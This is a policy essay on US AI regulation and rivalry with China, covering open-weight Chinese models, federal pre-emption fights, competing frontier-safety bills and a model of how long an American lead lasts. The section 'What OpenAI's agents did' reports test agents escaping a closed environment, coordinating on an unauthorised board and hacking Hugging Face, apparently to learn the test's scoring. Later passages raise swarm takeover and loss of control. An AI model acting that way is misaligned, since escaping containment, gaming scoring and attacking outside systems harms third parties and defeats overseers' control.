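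A more sceptical view is that Mythos Preview was never so special. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and reported a claim by the security company Aisle that its own system, which it sells, beat Mythos in several tests. If the sceptical view is right, Anthropic's restriction gained less time than the dates suggest, but GLM-5.3's release was also less of a turning point.

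Competition among American companies also shortened the head start. By late June, OpenAI had made its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and it outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. Access to GPT-5.5-Cyber was still limited, but if one American company is less cautious than another, the more cautious company's restraint may lose its effect before any Chinese developer catches up.

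The evidence supports a temporary restriction more than a permanent one. Holding back Mythos Preview made sense in April, when no comparable model was freely downloadable and defenders had work to do. By October, the same restriction protected much less. A stronger American model released that month would have its own head start, and GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's tests suggest that the best American models were well ahead of GLM-5.3.

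### Will Beijing keep allowing this?

All of these arguments assume that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models. One prediction in July 2026 was that Beijing would soon stop them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's at the end of August, so the prediction was wrong at least about the following weeks.

Future Chinese models may not all be freely downloadable. In November the House chairmen wrote that Beijing had "reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models". Z.ai's two-week delay also suggests that Chinese developers no longer treat publication as automatic. Concordia AI, a consultancy that follows AI safety in China, called the delay the first time a Chinese developer had publicly postponed the release of weights for safety reasons, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai presented the delay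 as its own decision, and two weeks is short compared with the months for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Beijing has reasons both to allow and to restrict the release of free models. They spread Chinese technology abroad, which is official policy. But Chinese banks and hospitals also use vulnerable software, and nothing in a published model stops someone from using it to attack them. If the Chinese government worried about this, it would have much the same motive as Anthropic had in April.

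If Beijing did stop the releases, GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation but slowly become outdated, and the argument that limits on American models are pointless would be much weaker. Safety advocates would have good reason to welcome that. China hawks might find it more worrying, because the Chinese state could still use the newer models, and CAISI could no longer download and test them.

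## Does competition with China defeat AI regulation?

Competition with China is a good reason to avoid rules that would delay American models for many months, but a poor one for rejecting rules that make developers publish safety plans, report accidents and let outsiders check their work. Congress rejected proposals to override state AI laws for the sake of competition with China, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law on frontier models. Federal oversight therefore depended mostly on the companies' promises, while California and a few other states wrote binding rules.

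### The argument in three premises

Used against regulation, the race argument has three premises:

1. Rules slow American developers down.
2. If American developers slow down, they lose their lead over Chinese ones.
3. Losing the lead is worse than the harm the rules would prevent.

The argument works against a particular rule only if all three are true of it. Publishing a safety plan and waiting for a licence slow a developer by very different amounts, so the argument can work against one requirement but not the other.

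Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued for light regulation a few weeks after R1's release. He said export controls could limit China's access to chips but could not hold back its researchers, so the United States had to keep advancing its own technology. He credited American success on the internet to the national market that the Clinton administration and a Republican Congress had created together, and he thought a patchwork of state AI laws was perhaps the greatest threat to repeating that success. He said Democrats had to give up their fearful rhetoric about algorithms and Republicans had to stop attacking big technology companies.

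In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks all three premises. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any safeguard could. He agrees that security matters but argues that deregulation weakens it. Abiri teaches law at Peking University, which a China hawk might hold against him, but his main argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing.

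### How much do rules slow developers?

A rule can slow a developer by taking up money and staff, or by delaying the release of a finished model. Money is a small obstacle for companies that spend billions on computing power, so the delay matters more.

Neither Thierer nor Abiri reports how much safety rules cost a frontier developer. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That research is only loosely relevant to AI, because few polluting industries compete over leads of a few months.

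California provides a rough test of whether regulation makes American developers lose their lead. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam, in *United States*. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several of their strongest models in the following months. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trailed also rose slightly, from three months to four. American developers did not visibly lose their lead under the law, though they might have been even further ahead without it.

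The delays that made news had other causes. Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic later postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, its chief executive wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Industry mainly complains about having to follow many different state laws. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. He mentioned laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

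That is a real problem, but it has little to do with frontier safety. A safety bill that Utah considered in 2026 put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, so those duties would not have applied to a start-up. The leading state laws on frontier models also overlap a good deal, so a developer can do most of the compliance work once. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as common features.

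Some supporters of regulation think rules would help developers go faster. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He expects companies that can monitor and shut down their AI agents to win customers in riskier markets. A bank, for example, may well prefer such an agent. But developers would not need a law to make them invest in safety if it were always profitable.

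The first premise is therefore weak when applied to disclosure, reporting and ordinary audits. It is much stronger when applied to a law that requires approval before release, because developers must then wait for officials to decide, however long they take.

### Would a delay cost them the lead?

A rule that delays each model's release reduces the American lead less than one that slows research. Suppose every American model has to wait three months for approval while its developer trains the next one. Every release then comes three months later, so a lead of four to eight months shrinks to between one and five and stays there.

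If rules slowed American progress by 10%, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year, and a four-month lead would disappear in a little over three years. Both examples assume that Chinese developers keep their present pace, but they would probably slow down too, because they learn so much from American releases.

The country still has a model's capabilities when its release is delayed, because the developer can use the finished model internally and the government may be able to use it too. The developer loses sales, and foreign customers may choose a Chinese model in the meantime. The delay harms national power less than it harms the developer's business, unless the rule also covers internal use.

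Abiri disputes the second premise, arguing that no lead lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A percentage gap in test scores makes China look closer than it is, but the objection still holds when the gap is measured in months. If Chinese developers are half a year behind, any advantage an American company gains by skipping its safety tests will last about half a year.

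Thierer's side can answer that a short lead leaves less room for delay. That argument is stronger for people who think the race could soon produce a permanent winner, because every month would then matter. People who expect AI to keep spreading like other software have less reason to give up a safeguard to gain a month.

China's rules for chatbots did not stop its developers from coming within months of the American leaders. Regulated developers can therefore follow closely behind, but this does not show that safety testing takes little time or money, because Chinese rules have mostly covered what chatbots tell the public. Abiri finds the same fear of falling behind in both countries, which would help explain why neither has regulated AI much further.

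American bills also restrict the leading AI developers more than those behind them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the same threshold Biden used in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about a tenth of that. Even a lower threshold would be hard to enforce against DeepSeek, because it is based in Hangzhou and gives its models away.

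### Is losing the lead worse than the harm?

American models can cause the harm that rules are meant to prevent, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. A longer lead over China would not have prevented the break-in, and might have made it more dangerous, because the escaped models would have been stronger.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It includes incidents in which a model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A China hawk could reasonably think that losing military superiority would be worse than one such incident. But safety advocates mainly worry about a much larger catastrophe, in which nobody can control the most powerful systems.

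Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and misinformation worse in the near term, makes biological weapons easier to build in the medium term, and makes uncontrollable AI more likely in the long term. His near-term claim looks weakest now that Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, which no American law can recall. The long-term claim is stronger, because a country that wins the race by deploying a system it can't control gains nothing from its lead.

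The third premise involves two chances and two losses. A rule is worth having if

Δ*p* × *H* > Δ*q* × *C*

where Δ*p* is how much the rule lowers the chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, Δ*q* is how much the rule raises the chance of losing the lead, and *C* is the cost of losing it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. But for a duty to report accidents, Δ*q* is close to zero, so even someone who thinks that Chinese dominance would be the worst possible outcome can support it. For strict licensing, Δ*p* and Δ*q* could both be large, and people who agree about everything else can end up on opposite sides.

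### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The race argument got its biggest test in Congress over state laws. Supporters of pre-emption accepted less at each attempt.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium passed by the House | No state regulation of AI for ten years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Override laws on how developers build models, for three years |
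| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Bar new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Override only laws weaker than the federal one |

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI regulation warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from Trump's budget bill, with at least 52 of the 53 Republicans voting to remove it. The vote is a slightly misleading measure of support for state regulation, because the moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place. A senator could oppose that and still want a national standard.

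In December 2025, Trump tried to bypass Congress by issuing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws by itself. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, did not object in principle to federal rules displacing state ones, but his office replied that "only Congress" could create such a framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

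The White House also pressured Republicans in the states. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had proposed HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia still defeated a sitting Republican state senator in a primary that June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

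### What changed after Mythos

In March 2026 the White House was still warning Congress against new federal rule-making on AI. Its tone changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to pre-empt state safety laws.

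On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *AI Legislative Status*, by the law firm Buchanan, describes it as an attempt to balance national cybersecurity against support for American developers. The White House had accepted that the government should look at some models before release, though not Biden's view that developers should have a legal duty to report their tests.

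Two days later, six House members published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, led the group with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

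The draft proposed that states give up their laws on model development for three years in exchange for federal rules much like their own. Its penalties were stricter than the states'. State laws cap a developer's total liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million, whereas the draft allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day. The draft also covered disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

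Few people outside Congress liked the bargain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. The White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the pre-emption clause to get their laws struck down in court. They had an interest in keeping their powers, but they were also the only legislators who had passed any frontier safety rules.

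Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills so that fewer committees would have to agree on each one. They introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

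The race argument seems to have been weaker in Congress than it sounded in speeches. A week after Kimi K3's release, with Washington in a panic about Chinese competition, members of both parties introduced two bills on the same day to impose new duties on American developers. They did so because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier.

The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had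 not released.

### Republicans who wanted rules

On 14 September Trump said it was a "hoax" that AI would take over and destroy the world. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He had a point about their motives, since the largest companies can afford rules that their smaller rivals cannot, but the bills before Congress mostly exempt smaller companies.

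Several Republicans had already gone further than he wanted, or soon did:

- **Josh Hawley** wants the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems. He had proposed this with Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, in a bill that AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises. A day after Trump's post, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
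- **Nathaniel Moran** argues that Republicans can win in 2028 by answering voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. He also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats, according to Lau and colleagues.
- **Celeste Maloy** of Utah co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the new House bills. She said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that Utah should be free to set safeguards of its own. Her statement appears in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.
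- **Brett Guthrie**, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His committee was responsible for the FRONTIER Act.
- **Doug Fiefia** would let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

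Obernolte wanted to override state laws, which the White House had sought to do since 2025, but he also wanted binding federal rules, which it had resisted. The two Utah Republicans disagreed with the White House more directly, because they defended their state's right to regulate. These politicians all rejected the claim that rivalry with China ruled out mandatory safeguards, and they could do so without denying that China was a serious rival.

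### The attempt to pass a standard in time

Republicans had a reason to hurry once Democrats looked likely to win control of Congress in November. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would force through a weaker bill between the election and January. That bill might have been the FRONTIER Act or a bill on catastrophic risk that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

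*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces of his package could reach the House floor as one bill in December. The package's three-year override would have overridden a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and made frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. State laws on privacy, civil rights and how people use AI would have stayed in force.

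The plan depended on Democrats, who would soon have more power if they waited. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted developers to disclose any *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it. Obernolte did not sign on. Thune and Klobuchar had been far from a deal in October, and by 4 December Congress had passed neither bill.

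The revision gave up most of what industry wanted from a national standard. Because it sets only a federal floor, developers would still face California's stricter rules, and perhaps New York's next year. Peters, a Democrat, had supported the July bill partly because it would replace "a fifty-state patchwork", as he said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested making the rules uniform by making the federal law as strong as the strictest state law. That would give companies a single standard, but a stricter one than Thierer had in mind.

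States may make this harder. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If these laws start to conflict, the complaint that state laws form a patchwork will be much better founded than it was in 2025.

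### Oversight by promise

At the end of 2026 the federal government supervised frontier developers in three ways, none of which Congress had written into law.

The June order lets companies submit a new model for government review before release. The review is formally voluntary, but a company might hesitate to skip it after seeing the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 the same month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate licensing proposal would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach.

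On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, which is also voluntary, they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies have apparently promised to meet the deadline but are not legally required to. It is also unclear what an auditor who found something dangerous could do beyond telling the company and the government.

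The voluntary arrangement suits the administration, which can demand precautions without admitting that it regulates the industry. It suits the companies because promises are flexible. It also helps the country because an administration can change it in weeks when the technology changes. But it works worst when a company is under the most pressure to go faster, and a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

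Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the companies' interest in independent monitors but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he compared relying on promises to Washington's failure to regulate social media.

### Three bills for the next Congress

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The same week, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compared both with Trahan's revised bill, writing in Transformer, a publication that favours strong safety rules.

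| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs and Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for advanced models | Tests against government safety standards, before internal use as well |
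| Stopping a dangerous model | Government can block it | Government can block it | Commerce secretary can block it and issue emergency orders to halt |
| AI that improves AI | Disclosure and audits | No direct limit on pace | CAISI can limit the rate of progress and require human oversight |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ most in how strongly the race argument applies to them. The FRONTIER Act would require only paperwork and audits from a developer unless the government finds a serious danger, so the first premise barely applies to it. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would have to wait for approval of every advanced model, and the burden would depend on whether the regulator could hire enough people who understand the models. Schiff's bill is close to a proposal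 that Sam Altman made in 2023 and later called disastrous.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve or what the developer puts into building them, which could mean a ban on fully automated AI research. These limits would slow American developers by design, so supporters have to argue that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, or that the added safety would be worth losing some of it. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

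The bill's weakness is that, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By then, at the present lag, Chinese developers would long since have matched the American models the bill was written to address.

Democrats will also need Republican votes to pass any of the three bills. They will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. In early December, Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

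## Can the United States slow down with China a few months behind?

Under simple assumptions, American developers with a five-month lead over China could work at half speed for 10 to 20 months before losing it. That would give them only five to ten extra months for safety work, unless Washington also slowed China down or Beijing agreed to slow down too. Washington began to debate this seriously in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress and President Trump refused. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI but did not agree to limit its development.

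### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but between 11 and 13 July they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

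In August, METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

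The incident, in which China had no part, hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But it gave safety advocates an example they had lacked in 2023 of a large group of AI agents working together on an attack that no human had asked for.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies, and used the letter's phrase for his own plan.

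His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which he said agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nobody can test that forecast yet, and his company, Anthropic, competes with the one whose agents escaped, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

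Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models could teach them a great deal, so an extra year or two would be worth having. He proposed three steps:

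1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

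He also wanted to slow China down. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked Washington not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his view that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

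Anthropic had a lot to gain from this plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A universal slowdown could protect its position, and restrictions on Chinese developers would weaken its cheapest competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei within hours. OpenAI had no lead to protect, by Karpf's account, but a company that is behind also benefits if the leader slows down. Altman did make a sacrifice by postponing OpenAI's share sale until 2027 over safety concerns.

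### Replies that crossed party lines

Most of the replies came within a few days. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* and the Straits Times article report most of them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times carries Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply, citing Reuters.

| Politician or adviser | Affiliation | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
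| Donald Trump | Republican, president | No slowdown and no new guardrails |
| Mike Johnson | Republican, House speaker | No moratorium or emergency session, because China would overtake |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Hold AI companies accountable, but stay ahead of China |
| David Sacks | Adviser to Trump | Companies may slow down on their own, without special legal treatment |
| John Thune | Republican, Senate leader | Negotiate a law on catastrophic risks with Democrats |
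| Anna Paulina Luna | Republican, Florida | Call a special session of Congress on AI |
| Chuck Schumer | Democrat, Senate leader | Brief all senators in secret, and legislate if Trump does not act |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent, Vermont | Ban superintelligent AI and pause work on advanced systems |

Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Luna, also a House Republican, wanted an emergency session. Thune was looking for a bipartisan bill while Trump called the danger a hoax.

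Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Sanders wanted a pause, while others preferred safety reviews or a requirement to report serious risks. Schumer's request for a briefing covered both the testing of frontier models and China's access to advanced chips, so it would have interested hawks as well as safety advocates. Hillary Clinton reached the opposite conclusion to Johnson's about China and wanted Washington to use Xi's coming visit to enlist the Chinese in controlling AI.

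Johnson's warning about a moratorium applies more to Sanders than to Amodei, who had ruled out stopping. Sacks replied to Amodei more directly. He said companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without waiting for permission, and should stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law and "form a cartel". He added that they already had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

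Sacks is right that no law forces Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less cautious one, which would then make the country's most advanced models. Amodei calls for coordination to address this, although an agreement among the largest developers could also shut out smaller ones.

### How long would the lead last?

A simple model makes the disagreement about China easier to see. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

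Let *L* be the American lead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. American developers slow to a fraction *s* of that pace. A share *a* of Chinese progress is independent of American work and continues as before. The rest depends on learning from American developers, so it slows down with them. In each month, Chinese developers then make

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

months of normal progress. American developers make *s*, so the gap closes by *a*(1 − *s*) each month. The lead is gone after

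*T* = *L* / (*a*(1 − *s*))

months. With a five-month lead and American developers at half speed, *T* is 10 months if all Chinese progress is independent and 20 months if half of it is.

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but gains less time each month, and the two effects cancel out. The time gained before the lead runs out is (1 − *s*)*T* = *L*/*a*, which is five or ten months in these examples, however sharply American developers slow down. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, so with these numbers the United States would lose its lead under his plan unless the measures against China also worked.

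Chip controls can be included by assuming that they reduce the independent part of Chinese progress. In the table, *L* is still five months and American developers still move at half speed.

| Chinese progress | Lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 months | 5 months |
| Half independent | 20 months | 10 months |
| Half independent, and chip controls cut that half by a quarter | 40 months | 20 months |
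| Half independent, and chip controls cut that half by half | no limit | no limit |

In the last case, Chinese developers also progress at half their normal speed, so they never catch up. A fairly modest effect from chip controls therefore greatly extends how long the United States can go slowly.

Nobody has measured *a*, which describes how fast Chinese developers would move if American progress slowed. The best available clue is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported by ChinaTalk. According to the estimate, the sixteenfold American advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and distillation recovers about half of that lead. This suggests that Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, but it describes how far behind they would be without copying, so it does not give a value for *a*.

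ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. It adds about two months to the measured lead to account for American companies' unreleased models. With a lead of seven months, the extra time rises to seven months if Chinese progress is fully independent and 14 months if half of it is.

The same estimate can be used to calculate roughly how much limiting computing power would shorten the American lead. If sixteen times as much computing power, or four doublings, is equal to 13 months of progress, one doubling is equal to a little over three. American labs that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead. That is much less than most people would expect from halving computing power, but still a large part of a five-month lead.

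The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Chinese developers can go on learning from American models that are already public. The lead might therefore shrink quickly at first, then more slowly as there was less left to copy.
- AI systems that improve AI could make progress speed up, so that a five-month lead was worth far more than it is now.
- Beijing might spend more if it saw a chance to overtake, or it might take the opportunity to slow down.
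- One American company that refused to slow down would keep the frontier moving, and Chinese developers could learn from that company.

Another assumption in the model is that American developers slow their research. ChinaTalk expects that delaying only the release of finished AI models would preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would wait longer for a model to copy. Such delays would do less to reduce dangers inside the developer's own laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face started.

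### The case for continuing to race

Many people in the industry believe the first company to master recursive self-improvement will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it. If they are right, a few months' lead could decide which country controls the most powerful technology in history. Americans who fear what the Chinese government would do with that power have good reason not to give up any of the lead. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks has put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

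That argument is hard to reconcile with his advice to Amodei. If every month matters to the country, a company's voluntary slowdown sets the country back as much as one required by law.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing could end badly in three ways. One is that the United States might lose. Another is that the race might lead to war, because neither side could be sure who was ahead, and a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They think nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over research that looks harmless, but more likely to if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would also become more dangerous.

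The remaining danger, that humans lose control of AI systems, is the most awkward for people who want to race. If AI can improve itself fast enough to make a short lead permanent, its developers will have very little time to check whether it is safe. Faster self-improvement therefore increases both the advantage of being first and the risk of losing control.

Supporters of racing can reply that China will build an unsafe system anyway, and that an unsafe American one is no worse. This argument is strong only if China would build its system soon after the United States, without American help, and would be no more careful. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years urging Washington to take Chinese competition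 seriously.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it for lasting dominance. They quote *The most dangerous fiction*, in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI competition, concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies with an interest in government support.

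The evidence for this view is mostly what China has not done. Its AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and its leaders do not speak in public as if they were trying to win such a race. Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they were pursuing a monopoly. When Xi visited Washington, he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could endanger the Communist Party's rule, so the party has its own reason to fear a system it cannot control.

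Other evidence suggests that China is competing seriously. It has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Xi is spending heavily to make the country self-sufficient in everything from chips to models. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* notes that Xi, like Trump, has resisted calls to slow AI down. China gives up little by making speeches about human control of AI while it is behind.

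People inside the Chinese companies may also feel that they are in a race, whatever the government intends. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expected AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves, but thought that other companies would automate it even if he held DeepSeek back. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu is one engineer writing about companies and careers, but his reasoning closely resembles what American developers say about China.

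Judging by public evidence, China is trying hard to match American models and make its own chips, but it does not appear to have a national programme to reach superintelligence first. Public evidence might not reveal a secret programme, but such a programme would still need a great many chips, and DeepSeek's founder reportedly expects China's chip shortage to last at least three years.

How long the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends less on China's intentions than American politicians suggest. A Chinese developer that only wants to sell cheap models will still erode that lead by continuing to improve them. Intentions matter much more for a treaty, because a government that is not racing has less to give up. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

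### A longer lead, spent on safety

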